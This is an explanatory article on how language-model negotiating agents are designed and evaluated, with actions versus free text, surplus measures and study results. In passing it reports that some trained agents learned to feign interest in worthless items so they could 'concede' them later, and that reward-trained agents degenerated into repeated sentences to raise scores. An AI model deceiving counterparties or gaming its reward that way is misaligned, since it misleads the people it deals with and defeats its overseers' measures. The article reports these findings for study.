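# Restricting language-model negotiators to a fixed set of actions, and what is lost without free text

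## How language models bargain, and four ways to combine actions with words

In automated negotiation, computer programs bargain on behalf of people or firms. Many of these programs are now large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop by ordinary software. In each pass through the loop, called a turn, the software gives the model its instructions and the history so far, carries out what the model writes or passes it to the other side, and returns the reply to the model.

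Firms already use such agents. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, mention that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They also describe *Project Deal*, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in which employees' agents traded real belongings without human intervention. Developers of these agents must decide what a turn may contain. An agent may write freely or have to pick from a short list of moves, such as offer, accept, reject and quit. Many systems combine the two.

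### One sale and how to measure it

A seller will accept no less than $80 for a second-hand desk, and a buyer will pay no more than $120. These limits are their reservation prices, and each side knows only its own. The prices between them form the bargaining range, where both sides gain from a deal. If they settle at $95, the buyer gains 120 − 95 = $25 and the seller gains 95 − 80 = $15, for a total of $40. A side's surplus share is its part of that total, so the buyer gets 25/40 = 62.5% and the seller 37.5%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the buyer's share, (b − p)/(b − s), where b is the buyer's limit, s is the seller's limit and p is the price.

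Bargaining usually proceeds by alternating offers. One side proposes, and the other either accepts or refuses and keeps bargaining, normally with a counter-offer. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) works out how two rational players would divide a pie this way. If a round of delay shrinks the pie's value to a fraction d1 for the first proposer and d2 for the other player, the first proposer gets (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2) of the pie. When both fractions are 0.9, that is about 53%, or $21 of the $40 in the desk sale. The players don't need words, because patience alone determines the split. But they know the size of the pie, unlike the two people haggling over the desk.

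Researchers who run thousands of negotiations need a few summary figures. One is the agreement rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal. A high rate is not always good, because if the seller's minimum were $120 and the buyer's maximum $80, the right outcome would be no sale. Another is efficiency, the gain the two sides realize together as a percentage of the most they could have realized. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) defines it as the sum of everyone's value at the actual outcome divided by the sum at the best one. For the desk, efficiency shows only whether a sale took place, since a sale at any price yields the full $40 and a failure yields nothing. It is more useful when the parties also bargain over quantity or delivery, because they can then agree and still miss some of the possible gains.

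A loss-making deal leaves one side worse off than no deal. At a price of $125, the buyer loses $5 and the seller gains $45. The total gain is still $40, so efficiency is still 100%. Because efficiency measures only the total, researchers who want to detect loss-making deals have to count them separately.

Current models do well on some of these measures and unevenly on others. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models over a quantity and a payment, where only the buyer knew the state of demand. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, before losses from delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and at the experiment's discount rates, they lost 21–34% of the possible gain to delay. Models in the weakest tier accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle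 tier and zero for the strongest.

Agreement is now so common that the agreement rate no longer distinguishes good negotiators from mediocre ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *TERMS-Bench*, which tested 13 models against a programmed counterpart. The leading models closed nearly every feasible deal but differed in how much of the gain they kept. The test's main score multiplies the share of feasible deals an agent closes by the share of the gain it takes in those deals. An agent that closes 90% of feasible deals and takes 62.5% of the gain in them keeps about 56% overall.

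### Why talk that binds nobody can still matter

Even if only offers and acceptances directly change the outcome, the words around them can influence it. Economists call such words cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that these messages change what the listener believes, and the listener then acts on those beliefs.

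In their example, a firm called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs, one suited to high ability and the other to low ability. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie. She tells Rayco her ability, Rayco believes her, and both do better than if she had kept quiet. But if the high-ability job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim.

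Most bargaining falls between those extremes, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the theory for this middle ground. When a speaker has a moderate motive to exaggerate, a listener can believe her coarse claims but not her precise ones. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she does best when Rayco believes it is 10 points higher than it is, with errors in either direction hurting her equally. She can say only "below 30" or "above 30", and Rayco then assumes the average of the group she names, which is 15 or 65. If her ability is 20, she would like Rayco to believe 30. Telling the truth leaves Rayco's belief 15 points too low for her, while lying leaves it 35 points too high, so she tells the truth. The line falls at 30 because a Sally of exactly that ability would like Rayco to believe 40, which is halfway between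 15 and 65, so she does equally well with either claim. As her motive to exaggerate grows, the line moves down, and when she wants Rayco to overestimate her by 25 points, it reaches zero and her claims carry no information.

In theory, it is always consistent for the listener to ignore everything and for the speaker, knowing this, to babble. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd where people share a language and have no reason to deceive, and add that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models also lie less than the theory suggests. Reputation and repeated dealings can also make talk credible, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, but two agents that bargain only once over a desk have neither.

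The buyer and seller of the desk have conflicting interests over its price. Every buyer would like the seller to think that $90 is the limit, so the seller learns little from hearing it. A threat to walk away above $100 is no more credible, because a buyer with a true limit of $120 still gains $10 by paying $110. Yet both sides lose if they miss a deal that would benefit them both, and that shared interest leaves some room for honest signals. *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) demonstrated its title's claim in theory. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) then found an example in millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. The paper's interpretation is that some sellers use a round number to show that they will take less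 for a quick sale, and that more patient sellers avoid round numbers because the low offers would cost them too much.

That signal was a price with no sentence attached, so an agent restricted to numbers can still communicate, but in far fewer ways. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that two model agents dividing scarce supplies reached a joint efficiency of 18.0% without messages and 63.2% with them, though that game rewards coordination more than haggling.

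### The same turn in four forms

An agent's action vocabulary is the list of moves it can make, each with a fixed form and effect. Free text means messages in ordinary language whose wording the rules do not limit. A binding action is a move that changes the state of the negotiation under the rules. For example, once an agent formally offers $95, the other side can accept the offer and complete the sale.

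Suppose the seller of the desk has asked for $110 and the buyer's agent is about to offer $95. Designers can combine that offer with words in four ways.

| Form | What the buyer's agent produces | What counts as the move |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | "The top is scratched. I could do $95 and pick it up today." | Whatever a person or a program later reads out of the conversation |
| Text beside a binding action | The same message, together with `offer(price=95)` | The offer; the message commits nobody |
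| Action first, then words | `propose(price=95)`, which a second step turns into the same message | The label sets the price, and the words have to fit it |
| Action only | `offer(price=95)` | The offer |

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), models negotiated only in text. Each model wrote a private note and then a public message, and signaled agreement with a fixed phrase. A game counted as a "soft" agreement when the two sides' private positions matched, and as a "hard" agreement when both sides had also used the phrase. Claude 2, a 2023 model, reached soft agreement with a copy of itself in 61% of games and hard agreement in 26%. The gap arises because the researchers inferred the result from the text afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues describe a related problem, that a price mentioned in a sentence may be an offer or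 only a remark.

Their own system pairs text with a binding action. The model first writes private reasoning, then issues up to three tool calls, which are structured commands that the software executes. The available commands are to make an offer, answer an offer, send a message, or quit. In *TERMS-Bench*, the model returns a decision, a price and a message together, and only the decision and the price affect the result. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) instructs the model to write two or three sentences of dialogue followed by an action in JSON, a common format for structured data. In all of these designs the model produces both the text and the action, and the format does not guarantee that they agree.

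An agent can choose an action before it chooses the words. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses one component to choose a dialogue act, a short label for what an utterance does, and another to put it into words. A buyer who calls $275 a little high for a ten-year-old television and asks "How about 150?" has performed `propose(price=150)`. This act guides the wording but does not commit the buyer to the price. To close the sale in the paper's task, one side still had to enter a formal offer and the other had to accept it. Whether the action comes first and whether it is binding are therefore separate design choices.

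An actions-only agent sends no sentences. Liang and Xu ran one part of their experiment this way, and in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) both people and models exchanged only prices, within a bargaining range of $225,000 to $235,000. Any of the four forms can include private reasoning, so a model may reason at length in words but show its opponent only a number.

### From bare offers to sentences

The simplest form, in which agents exchange offers without language, is also the oldest. Researchers on automated negotiation mostly built agents of this kind before language models. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, wrote that a negotiating agent must at least be able to make proposals and respond to them. In 2020, *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* still described the field's most common protocol as one in which agents can only make a proposal,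 accept the last one, or end the talks.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, were the first to train agents end to end to bargain in words. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls that each person valued differently, and trained neural networks on them. Scores were based on the division that each side entered separately after the chat, and both sides scored zero if their entries conflicted. An agent that only imitated the human dialogues gave in too easily and scored 4.7 points out of 10 against people's 5.8. Further training toward a high score, with a planning step that simulated the rest of the conversation, made the agent tougher. It got 8.0 points per agreed deal to people's 7.1, but it reached agreement in only 57.2% of dialogues, down from 76.5%. Without being programmed to, some of the agents also learned to feign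 interest in a worthless item so they could "concede" it later.

The next year, He and colleagues studied a richer set of 6,682 dialogues, in which people bargained over real Craigslist advertisements. Participants could chat freely and used separate buttons to make an offer, accept, reject or quit. In the chat, they embellished their descriptions of the goods, appealed to sympathy and offered extras. In the television sale, the two sides agreed on $225 with free delivery, but the formal offer recorded only the $225.

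Modern language models write fluently without any such training, so a designer can quickly choose what form each turn takes. New technical standards leave that choice open. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025, specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages. As Albayaydh and Zhao observe, it does not ensure that a negotiation ends well for anyone.

Jennings and colleagues described the drawbacks of bare offers in 2001. An agent that hears only "no" cannot tell why the other side refused, how close the two are, or which term to change. A counter-offer helps, but an agent confined to proposals still cannot explain that an item is out of stock until next month, or persuade the other side to value something differently. However, a fixed set of actions provides a record that software can check, an unambiguous moment of agreement, and a chance to block a loss-making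 deal before it takes effect. Allowing free text alongside those actions lets agents explain and persuade, but it also leaves room for pressure and for promises that never reach the formal offer. How much a designer loses by removing the free text depends on what it was contributing, which may differ between a one-price sale and a contract with a dozen terms.

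## Choosing the actions and fixing what each one commits an agent to

Suppose the buyer of the desk writes, "These go for $90 online, but I might stretch to $95 if you threw in the lamp." The $90 is the market price and the $95 is hypothetical. If the seller answers "$95 works", a reader cannot be sure whether the desk has sold, or whether the lamp goes with it. Bergemann and colleagues call this the measurement problem. Software that cannot identify which prices are offers cannot compute either side's gain, track how fast each side concedes, or determine whether the talks ended in a deal. A person or a second model has to read every transcript, and the second model makes its own mistakes. The problem also affects training, because a negotiator that learns from its results needs a reliable payoff for each of thousands of practice negotiations.

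An audit by Albayaydh and Zhao illustrates how large the error can be. Pairs of agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, divided two goods in free text. A program then searched the transcripts for the word ACCEPT and for a split in a set form. An early version of the program found agreement in 70% of negotiations, and a corrected version found it in 90% of a fresh run of 30. The researchers read the three remaining "failures" and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agent never wrote ACCEPT, and in the other, it wrote the word on the same line as the split instead of on its own line. In the third, an agent added ACCEPT to its own new proposal, so there was no deal. The agents had therefore agreed in 29 of the 30 negotiations, or about 97%, and the program probably accounted for most of the failures in the early figure. In a separate auction test, another program took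 the first number in a model's reply as its bid, but that number was a step label in the model's reasoning.

An action vocabulary solves this problem if every move has one meaning. Existing designs show that ensuring this takes more care than listing the moves.

### Six tools and 15,000 negotiations

In Bergemann and colleagues' system, an agent acts through six tools. `make_offer` proposes a price, with an optional field for extras that don't affect the payoffs. `respond_to_offer` accepts or rejects the other side's pending offer, and accepting ends the negotiation at that price. `quit_negotiation` ends the negotiation without a sale. `send_message` delivers free text and has no other effect, `search_price` returns the item's highest and lowest past prices, and `wait_for_response` passes the turn. An appendix adds a seventh tool that lets simulated time pass as a tactical delay.

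A negotiation starts with the seller's listing price and lasts at most ten rounds. An agent can make at most three calls per turn, which limits what it can explain. A seller that formally rejects a bid, makes a counter-offer and hands over the turn has used all three calls and cannot also send a message. In the paper's sample records, agents skip the formal rejection and name a new price.

An agent's payoff is its gain from the sale. The formal definition assigns a payoff of minus infinity to a side that trades beyond its limit. The prompts forbid such trades and require the agent to calculate its payoff before deciding. The software still accepts these trades, so the researchers can count loss-making deals.

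The items came from 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon listings. For each one, the researchers drew the seller's minimum from 60–90% of the lowest past price and the buyer's maximum from a much wider span, 40% of the lowest past price to slightly above the highest. About 65% of such draws produce a bargaining range, a set of prices acceptable to both sides. The tournament used 400 listings with a range and 200 without. Five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, for a total of 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations.

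The surplus shares and agreement rates below come from the listings with a bargaining range. For the listings without one, the last column gives the share in which the model, as seller, sold below its minimum.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer / seller | Agreement rate as buyer / seller | Loss-making sales with no range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% / 77.0% | 98.0% / 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 72.6% | 96.7% / 91.7% | 0.7% |
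| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% / 57.7% | 94.0% / 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% / 49.6% | 94.4% / 92.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% / 57.6% | 86.4% / 94.9% | 1.9% |

OpenAI's o3 bargained hardest and agreed most often. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It gave up about 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest rate of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among buyers, at 67% of its remaining margin per round, yet it had the smallest surplus share and the lowest agreement rate. These are associations across only five models, and a model's concession rate may reflect how capable it is. Sellers took most of the gain in nearly every pairing, perhaps because they always named the first price.

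When a bargaining range existed, every model made loss-making deals in fewer than 1% of negotiations. Without a range, the rate depended heavily on the opponent. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The percentages work out to 55 loss-making sales across the tournament's no-range cases, 50 of them to o3. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the pressure of o3's aggressive bargaining. But every agent could send messages throughout, so the tournament results don't separate the effect of o3's prices from that of its words.

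### Five moves and an exact copy

Xia, He and colleagues (2024) use a smaller set of actions in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*. Each reply has a private thought, a short message and one of five actions: `[BUY] $95`, `[SELL] $110`, `[REJECT]`, `[DEAL] $95` or `[QUIT]`. The agent chooses the price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same five actions in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Each side has only four of them, because only the buyer can use `[BUY]` and only the seller can use `[SELL]`.

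`[DEAL]` has the strictest rule. An agent may use it only after the other side has made an offer, and must repeat that offer exactly, including the item and quantity. If the seller has offered the desk at $100, the buyer cannot write `[DEAL] $98`. A program can check the rule by comparing two strings.

The other designs link an acceptance to an offer differently. In Bergemann and colleagues' system, the agent accepts with a plain "true", so it has no price to miscopy. Albayaydh and Zhao require an acceptance to name the offer it refers to, which also works when several offers are open. Requiring the agent to copy the price exactly can expose a misunderstanding that a plain "true" would hide. If an agent has misread $100 as $90, it will write $90, and the software can stop the sale.

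That protection works only if the software applies the rule. Xia and colleagues put their rules in the prompts, and some of the weaker models of the time didn't follow them. In one transcript, Baichuan2-13B, the buyer, acted as a seller and issued `[SELL] $40`. ChatGPT, the seller, replied `[DEAL] $40`. Neither move was legal, but the sale went through. Liu and colleagues enforce more of the rules in software. Their program intercepts any seller reply that breaks the format or goes below the seller's cost, and it ends the negotiation with a penalty if the buyer breaks the format or bids over its budget.

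Even when every move is legal, an agent's message can contradict its action. In another of Xia and colleagues' transcripts, a seller's messages offered a monitor for $400 and later for $395, but its action both times was `[REJECT]`. Under the rules, prices in messages were not binding, so the buyer never had an offer to accept. The seller also misjudged its own cost and refused bids well above it. It eventually quit, although the bargaining range was $86 wide.

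### Four rules to settle in advance

Designers often leave open whether a rejection ends the talks. In the five-move grammar, `[REJECT]` means that the agent is waiting for a new offer. In Albayaydh and Zhao's proposal, the only rejection is `reject_and_exit`, which ends the negotiation, so an agent that wants to continue has to make a counter-offer. This keeps both sides proposing prices, while a bare rejection reveals little and lets one side wait for the other to improve its own offer. Xia and colleagues noticed that their sellers tended to do this. If a designer wants both kinds of refusal, they should be separate actions, so that an agent that means "not at that price" does not end the talks by accident.

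A designer must also decide whether a counter-offer cancels the offer it answers. Suppose the seller offers $100, the buyer counters with $90, and the seller rejects the $90. Bergemann and colleagues' tool descriptions don't specify whether the buyer can still accept the $100. The five-move grammar seems to allow it, since the $100 is still the seller's previous offer. Keeping old offers open favors the side that receives them, because the buyer can try lower bids without risking the $100, and a seller who expects this will be slower to offer $100 at all. It is simpler to let every counter-offer cancel the offer before it, so that "accept" always refers to the only open offer.

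Quitting gives both sides a payoff of zero in all of these systems, which makes sense if the reservation prices already reflect each side's alternatives. A buyer who could get an equally good desk elsewhere for $105 should have a reservation price of $105, even if the desk is worth $120 to her.

If the round limit is reached without an agreement, both sides again get zero. The limit still affects the bargaining, because the last offer that the other side can answer is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the buyer starts and each side sends up to six messages. The seller sends the final message, but the buyer cannot reply to it, so the buyer makes the last offer that can be accepted.

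The following rules settle all four points for the desk sale. Each side takes one action per turn and may attach a message, but the message never changes the state.

| State at the start of a turn | `offer(price)` | `accept` | `reject` | `quit` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer is open | Legal; opens an offer | Illegal | Illegal | Legal; both get $0 |
| The other side's offer is open | Legal; cancels that offer and opens a new one | Legal; sale at the open price | Legal; cancels the offer and passes the turn | Legal; both get $0 |
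| The other side's offer is open, final turn | Illegal, since nobody could answer | Legal; sale at the open price | Legal; talks end, both get $0 | Legal; both get $0 |
| No offer is open, final turn | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Legal; both get $0 |
| The talks are over | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

Under these rules, an agent whose offer is rejected must make another offer or quit, so two agents cannot keep trading rejections until time runs out. The agent may repeat its old price, so it doesn't have to improve its offer without a counteroffer.

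In this example sale, the limit is six turns, the seller needs at least $80 and the buyer will pay at most $120. The last column shows what each side would gain at the open price.

| Turn | Action | Open offer afterwards | Buyer's / seller's gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller: `offer(110)` | $110 | $10 / $30 |
| 2 | Buyer: `offer(85)` | $85 | $35 / $5 |
| 3 | Seller: `reject` | None | – |
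| 4 | Buyer: `offer(95)` | $95 | $25 / $15 |
| 5 | Seller: `offer(100)` | $100 | $20 / $20 |
| 6 | Buyer: `accept` | Sale at $100 | $20 / $20 |

At turn 4, the buyer could not have accepted the original $110, because her own bid at turn 2 had canceled it. At turn 5, the seller gave up a certain $15 for a likely $20. The $20 was likely because the buyer could no longer bargain at the final turn and would get nothing if she refused. If he had known her limit, he could have asked for $119. A seventh turn would have given the buyer this advantage, because she could then have made the last offer the seller could answer.

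### Why quitting has to be an action

If the limits are reversed, the seller needs at least $120 and the buyer can pay at most $80. A deal at $100 would lose each side $20, but neither agent knows at the start that no price can suit them both.

One of Bergemann and colleagues' sample records shows how a quit action helps. A seller who needs $1,100 for a used laptop asks for $1,300, and a buyer who can pay at most $850 bids $800. The seller and then the buyer state their real limits, and the buyer quits on the fifth move. Stating the limits in free text saved time, because a series of prices could only have suggested them. But a buyer with a limit of $1,200 could have bluffed that it couldn't go above $850.

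Without a quit action, an agent in this position can still refuse every bad price until the round limit and leave with zero, but it could make a mistake on any of the remaining turns. If delay costs money, holding out may not be the best choice. Suppose each further turn costs the buyer of the desk $3 and eight turns remain. Waiting for the limit costs her $24, while buying at $100 loses her only $20, so a buyer who cares only about money should accept the loss. An agent instructed to reach a deal has a further reason to accept. This argument is based only on the payoffs. Neither Bergemann and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared the same agents with and without a quit action, so the size of the effect is unknown.

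Agents also have to use the quit action when they should. Xia and colleagues told theirs to quit if no acceptable price was available. But when GPT-4 sold to ChatGPT, 41% of the negotiations in which no price suited both sides still ended in a deal, and ChatGPT took the losses. With Mistral-7B as the seller, the figure was 92%. Each percentage comes from only about 40 cases, and the models are old. The 2025 models in the tournament rarely made such deals, except when o3 was the buyer.

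For agents that learn by trial and error, the payoff for quitting matters as much as the action itself. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. The buyer scored its share of the surplus for a deal within its budget, and zero for quitting or reaching the turn limit. The software never let the seller go below its cost, so when that cost exceeded the buyer's budget, any deal put the buyer over budget by at least the full difference and scored −1. Quitting was therefore clearly better than a bad deal. Training cut the rate at which the buyer bid over its budget from 10.35% to 0.10%.

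Bergemann and colleagues trained agents with a reward that lacked this distinction. The part that measured gains was zero both for walking away and for a loss-making deal, and positive for a profitable one, so an agent unsure whether a bargaining range existed had little to lose by closing. Their smaller agent, based on Qwen3-8B, initially sold at a loss in 4% of the no-range cases against o3-mini. Imitating transcripts from a stronger model reduced this to 0.25%, but training on the reward then raised it to 6.5%. A poor reward doesn't harm every model in this way, since the agent based on the larger Qwen3-14B stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

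The larger agent instead held out too much. Against GPT-4.1, imitation training raised its surplus share as a seller from 39% to 58%, but its agreement rate when a profitable deal was possible fell from 97% to 49%. Training on the reward raised the agreement rate to 99% but lowered the surplus share to 40%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit, which would discourage bad deals without rewarding early exits.

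### A proposal for the A2A and MCP protocols

All of these rules apply inside one laboratory's software. Agents from different companies need a shared version, and Albayaydh and Zhao proposed one in August 2026. In their design, negotiation messages travel inside the ordinary task messages of Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Agents send the negotiation messages through a tool connected by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for linking agents to tools and data. The tool accepts only messages in a valid form.

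For bargaining, the proposal defines three messages. An offer states the turn number, the deadline and the share of each item that the sender wants. An acceptance names the offer it accepts, and `reject_and_exit` ends the talks with a code for the reason. A checking program between the two agents logs every message. It returns any message that breaks a firm rule to its sender, and forwards suspicious but valid messages with a flag. For example, it flags an offer that is worse for the sender than the sender's previous one, because it may be a mistake.

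Two of the firm rules show how hard it is to specify a move exactly. One requires the two sides' latest claims on an item to total no more than 100%. Taken literally, this forbids ordinary haggling. If one agent claims 70% and the other then claims 60%, the total is 130% and the counter-offer is illegal. Another rule forbids an agent from making its offer worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason, which rules out steady concessions unless the agent explains them.

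To test the system, the researchers had two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of the good it prefers yields 400, so an even split is 75% efficient. The test compared free text, structured messages, and structured messages with the checking program. Each of two Meta models was tested in 30 negotiations per condition.

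With structured messages, both models reached agreement every time. In free text, Llama 3.1 8B reached agreement about 97% of the time after the audit, a difference of one negotiation. Llama 4 Scout reached agreement 93.3% of the time in free text, but had no similar audit. Among successful negotiations, Llama 3.1 8B had an efficiency of 75.3% in free text, 75.8% with structured messages and 78.2% with the checks. Its agents hardly improved on an even split. Llama 4 Scout gained more, rising from 76.1% in free text to 83.5% with structured messages and 82.8% with the checks. But the free-text agents were not prompted to look for trades that would benefit both sides, so the message format may not explain the whole gain.

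The checks mainly made the results more consistent. They reduced the standard deviation of efficiency from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.6 to 5.8 for Llama 4 Scout. The same model played both sides of every negotiation, so the trials did not test negotiations between agents built on different models, which a shared protocol would have to handle.

A second test used a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. The item was worth 90 to the bidder who valued it most, and that bidder won every trial with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once. In a third test, three agents had to divide five tasks, and they agreed in 1 of 24 attempts.

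## Dividing the work between the action and the words

An agent that both talks and acts can contradict itself, as the seller of the monitor did. A designer can reduce these conflicts by having the system choose the action first and then write words to fit it. A trained network, a formula or a planning program can choose the action. The alternative is to let one model write the message and the action together, and to train it on the results.

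### Choosing a dialogue act before the words

The 2018 negotiator from He and colleagues is split into a parser, a manager and a generator. Suppose it is selling the $275 television, and the buyer says the price is a little high, then asks, "How about 150?"

The parser converts the buyer's message into a dialogue act using hand-written rules that look for prices and key phrases. The first rule to match sets the label. The first price in a conversation is a `propose`, a new price after that is a `counter`, and a phrase such as "come down" with no price is a `vague-price`. Here the parser outputs `propose(price=150)` and drops the complaint about the listing price.

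The manager chooses the act for the reply. It is a small neural network that learned from human dialogues which act tends to follow which. Its input is the sequence of earlier acts and the basic facts of the sale, but none of the sentences. It receives prices on a scale where 1 is the agent's target and 0 is its worst acceptable price. The system sets the seller's target at the $275 listing price and its limit at 70% of that, or $192.50, so the buyer's $150 is −0.52 on this scale. A `counter` at 0.64 corresponds to about $245.

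The generator supplies the sentence. It searches a collection of human-written messages, with the prices blanked out, for one that made a counter-offer in reply to a proposal. It favors messages whose original context resembles the current conversation, picks one of the best matches partly at random, and fills in $245. Unlike the manager, the generator can use the full conversation, which it needs because a label such as `inform` does not contain the buyer's question.

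He and colleagues first trained the manager to imitate people. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. One version of the agent earned 1 for selling at its target price, 0 for a price midway between the listing price and the buyer's target, and −1 if the talks failed. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional network that composed its replies word by word with the same rewards.

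The agents trained to choose every word ended up repeating a few sentences. Three sentences made up 81.6% of what the price-maximizing agent wrote, and it almost always opened with "i can pick it up". The agent rewarded for fair prices and the one rewarded for long conversations each used only three sentences. None of these rewards depended on whether a sentence made sense, and the practice partner was a fixed network that would not end the negotiation over nonsense. Training an agent that chooses every word can therefore ruin its language while raising its score. If the agent chooses only dialogue acts, training can change only which act comes next and at what price, and the sentences still come from people.

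The researchers had paid workers chat with one of the agents or with another person. The workers then rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behavior. The last column of the table uses the price score described above.

| Partner | Human-likeness | Agreement rate | Average price score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Imitation, word by word | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
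| Imitation, dialogue acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
| Imitation, dialogue acts, prices set by a rule | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Rewarded for price, word by word | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Rewarded for price, dialogue acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |

The gap in human-likeness between word-based and act-based agents was not statistically significant before reinforcement learning, and grew to more than a point afterwards. But the act-based agent trained to maximize its price reached a deal in only 22% of chats. It had learned to state its target price and refuse to move from it, because its training partner usually gave in after a few turns, but this annoyed people.

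The perfect price score in the last row must be an average over completed sales only. If each failed chat counts as −1, as it did in training, this agent averaged 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56 against people. The imitation agent it started from averaged about −0.11. Separating acts from words kept the language intact while the strategy got worse. The version that did best on this measure, at about −0.08, used a learned sequence of acts but set prices by a simple rule, splitting the difference in every counter-offer.

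### A formula for the price and a model for the sentence

Xia and colleagues went further in 2024 and took the whole decision away from the model. They had noticed that language-model buyers opened much too high, with average first bids between 81% and 100% of their budgets. Their replacement, OG-Narrator, sets the buyer's price on turn t by the formula

p = (0.5 + 0.5 × t/T) × B

where B is the budget, T is the maximum number of turns and t starts at zero. If the seller's latest price is above p, the buyer bids p. Otherwise, the buyer accepts the seller's price.

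For the desk buyer, who has a budget of $120 and six turns, the formula gives offers of $60, $70, $80, $90, $100 and $110. If the seller starts at $110 and comes down by $5 at a time, the sale would go as follows.

| t | Formula's price | Seller's latest price | Buyer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | – | Bids $60 |
| 1 | $70 | $110 | Bids $70 |
| 2 | $80 | $105 | Bids $80 |
| 3 | $90 | $100 | Bids $90 |
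| 4 | $100 | $95 | Accepts $95 |

The language model is called only after the formula has produced an action. The software gives the model the product listing, the conversation so far and the action, and instructs it to write words that match the intention behind the action. The model first copies out the action, then writes a sentence or two to express it.

Xia and colleagues report that this raised the buyer's agreement rate from 26.67% to 88.88%. Those percentages match their results for Yi-34B-Chat, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, buying from ChatGPT. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first percentage counts negotiations that broke down over formatting errors as failures, while the second excludes them. With those negotiations excluded from both, the rate rises from 32.6% to 88.9%. The method also worked with Phi-2, a small model not trained for conversation. Phi-2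 completed 47 of 930 negotiations in the correct format on its own, and 890 when it only had to put the formula's decisions into words.

Part of the improvement came from a weak opponent. ChatGPT lost money overall as a seller against all seven models that used the formula, so it must often have sold below its own cost. When no price suited both sides, Yi-34B-Chat's agreement rate rose from 13% to 75%. The buyer profited from those deals, which a seller that held to its limit would have refused.

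Wording may also have mattered. The same formula set the bids for all seven models, yet when a profitable deal was possible, their agreement rates ranged from 76% for Mixtral-8x7B to 90% for Yi-34B-Chat. The sentences accompanying the bids therefore probably affected how the seller responded. The researchers did not test the formula without sentences, so it's unclear how much the wording contributed overall.

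Liu and colleagues object that designs like this one remove the model's strategic agency by handing the bidding to an outside component. In the desk sale, the buyer would bid $80 on its third turn whether the seller had just mentioned another interested buyer or a moving van arriving on Friday. The schedule is also easy to exploit. A seller who knows the formula can double the opening bid of $60 to find the $120 budget, then hold out for the final bid of $110.

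In return, the designer gets a buyer that cannot bid over its budget. This was a strong argument in 2024, when models often exceeded their budgets, but it has weakened since. In Liu and colleagues' tests two years later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never exceeded its budget when set to reason at length. A formula still guarantees that the buyer stays within budget, which even a reliable model cannot, but a check that blocks bids above the limit gives the same guarantee and leaves the rest of the strategy to the model.

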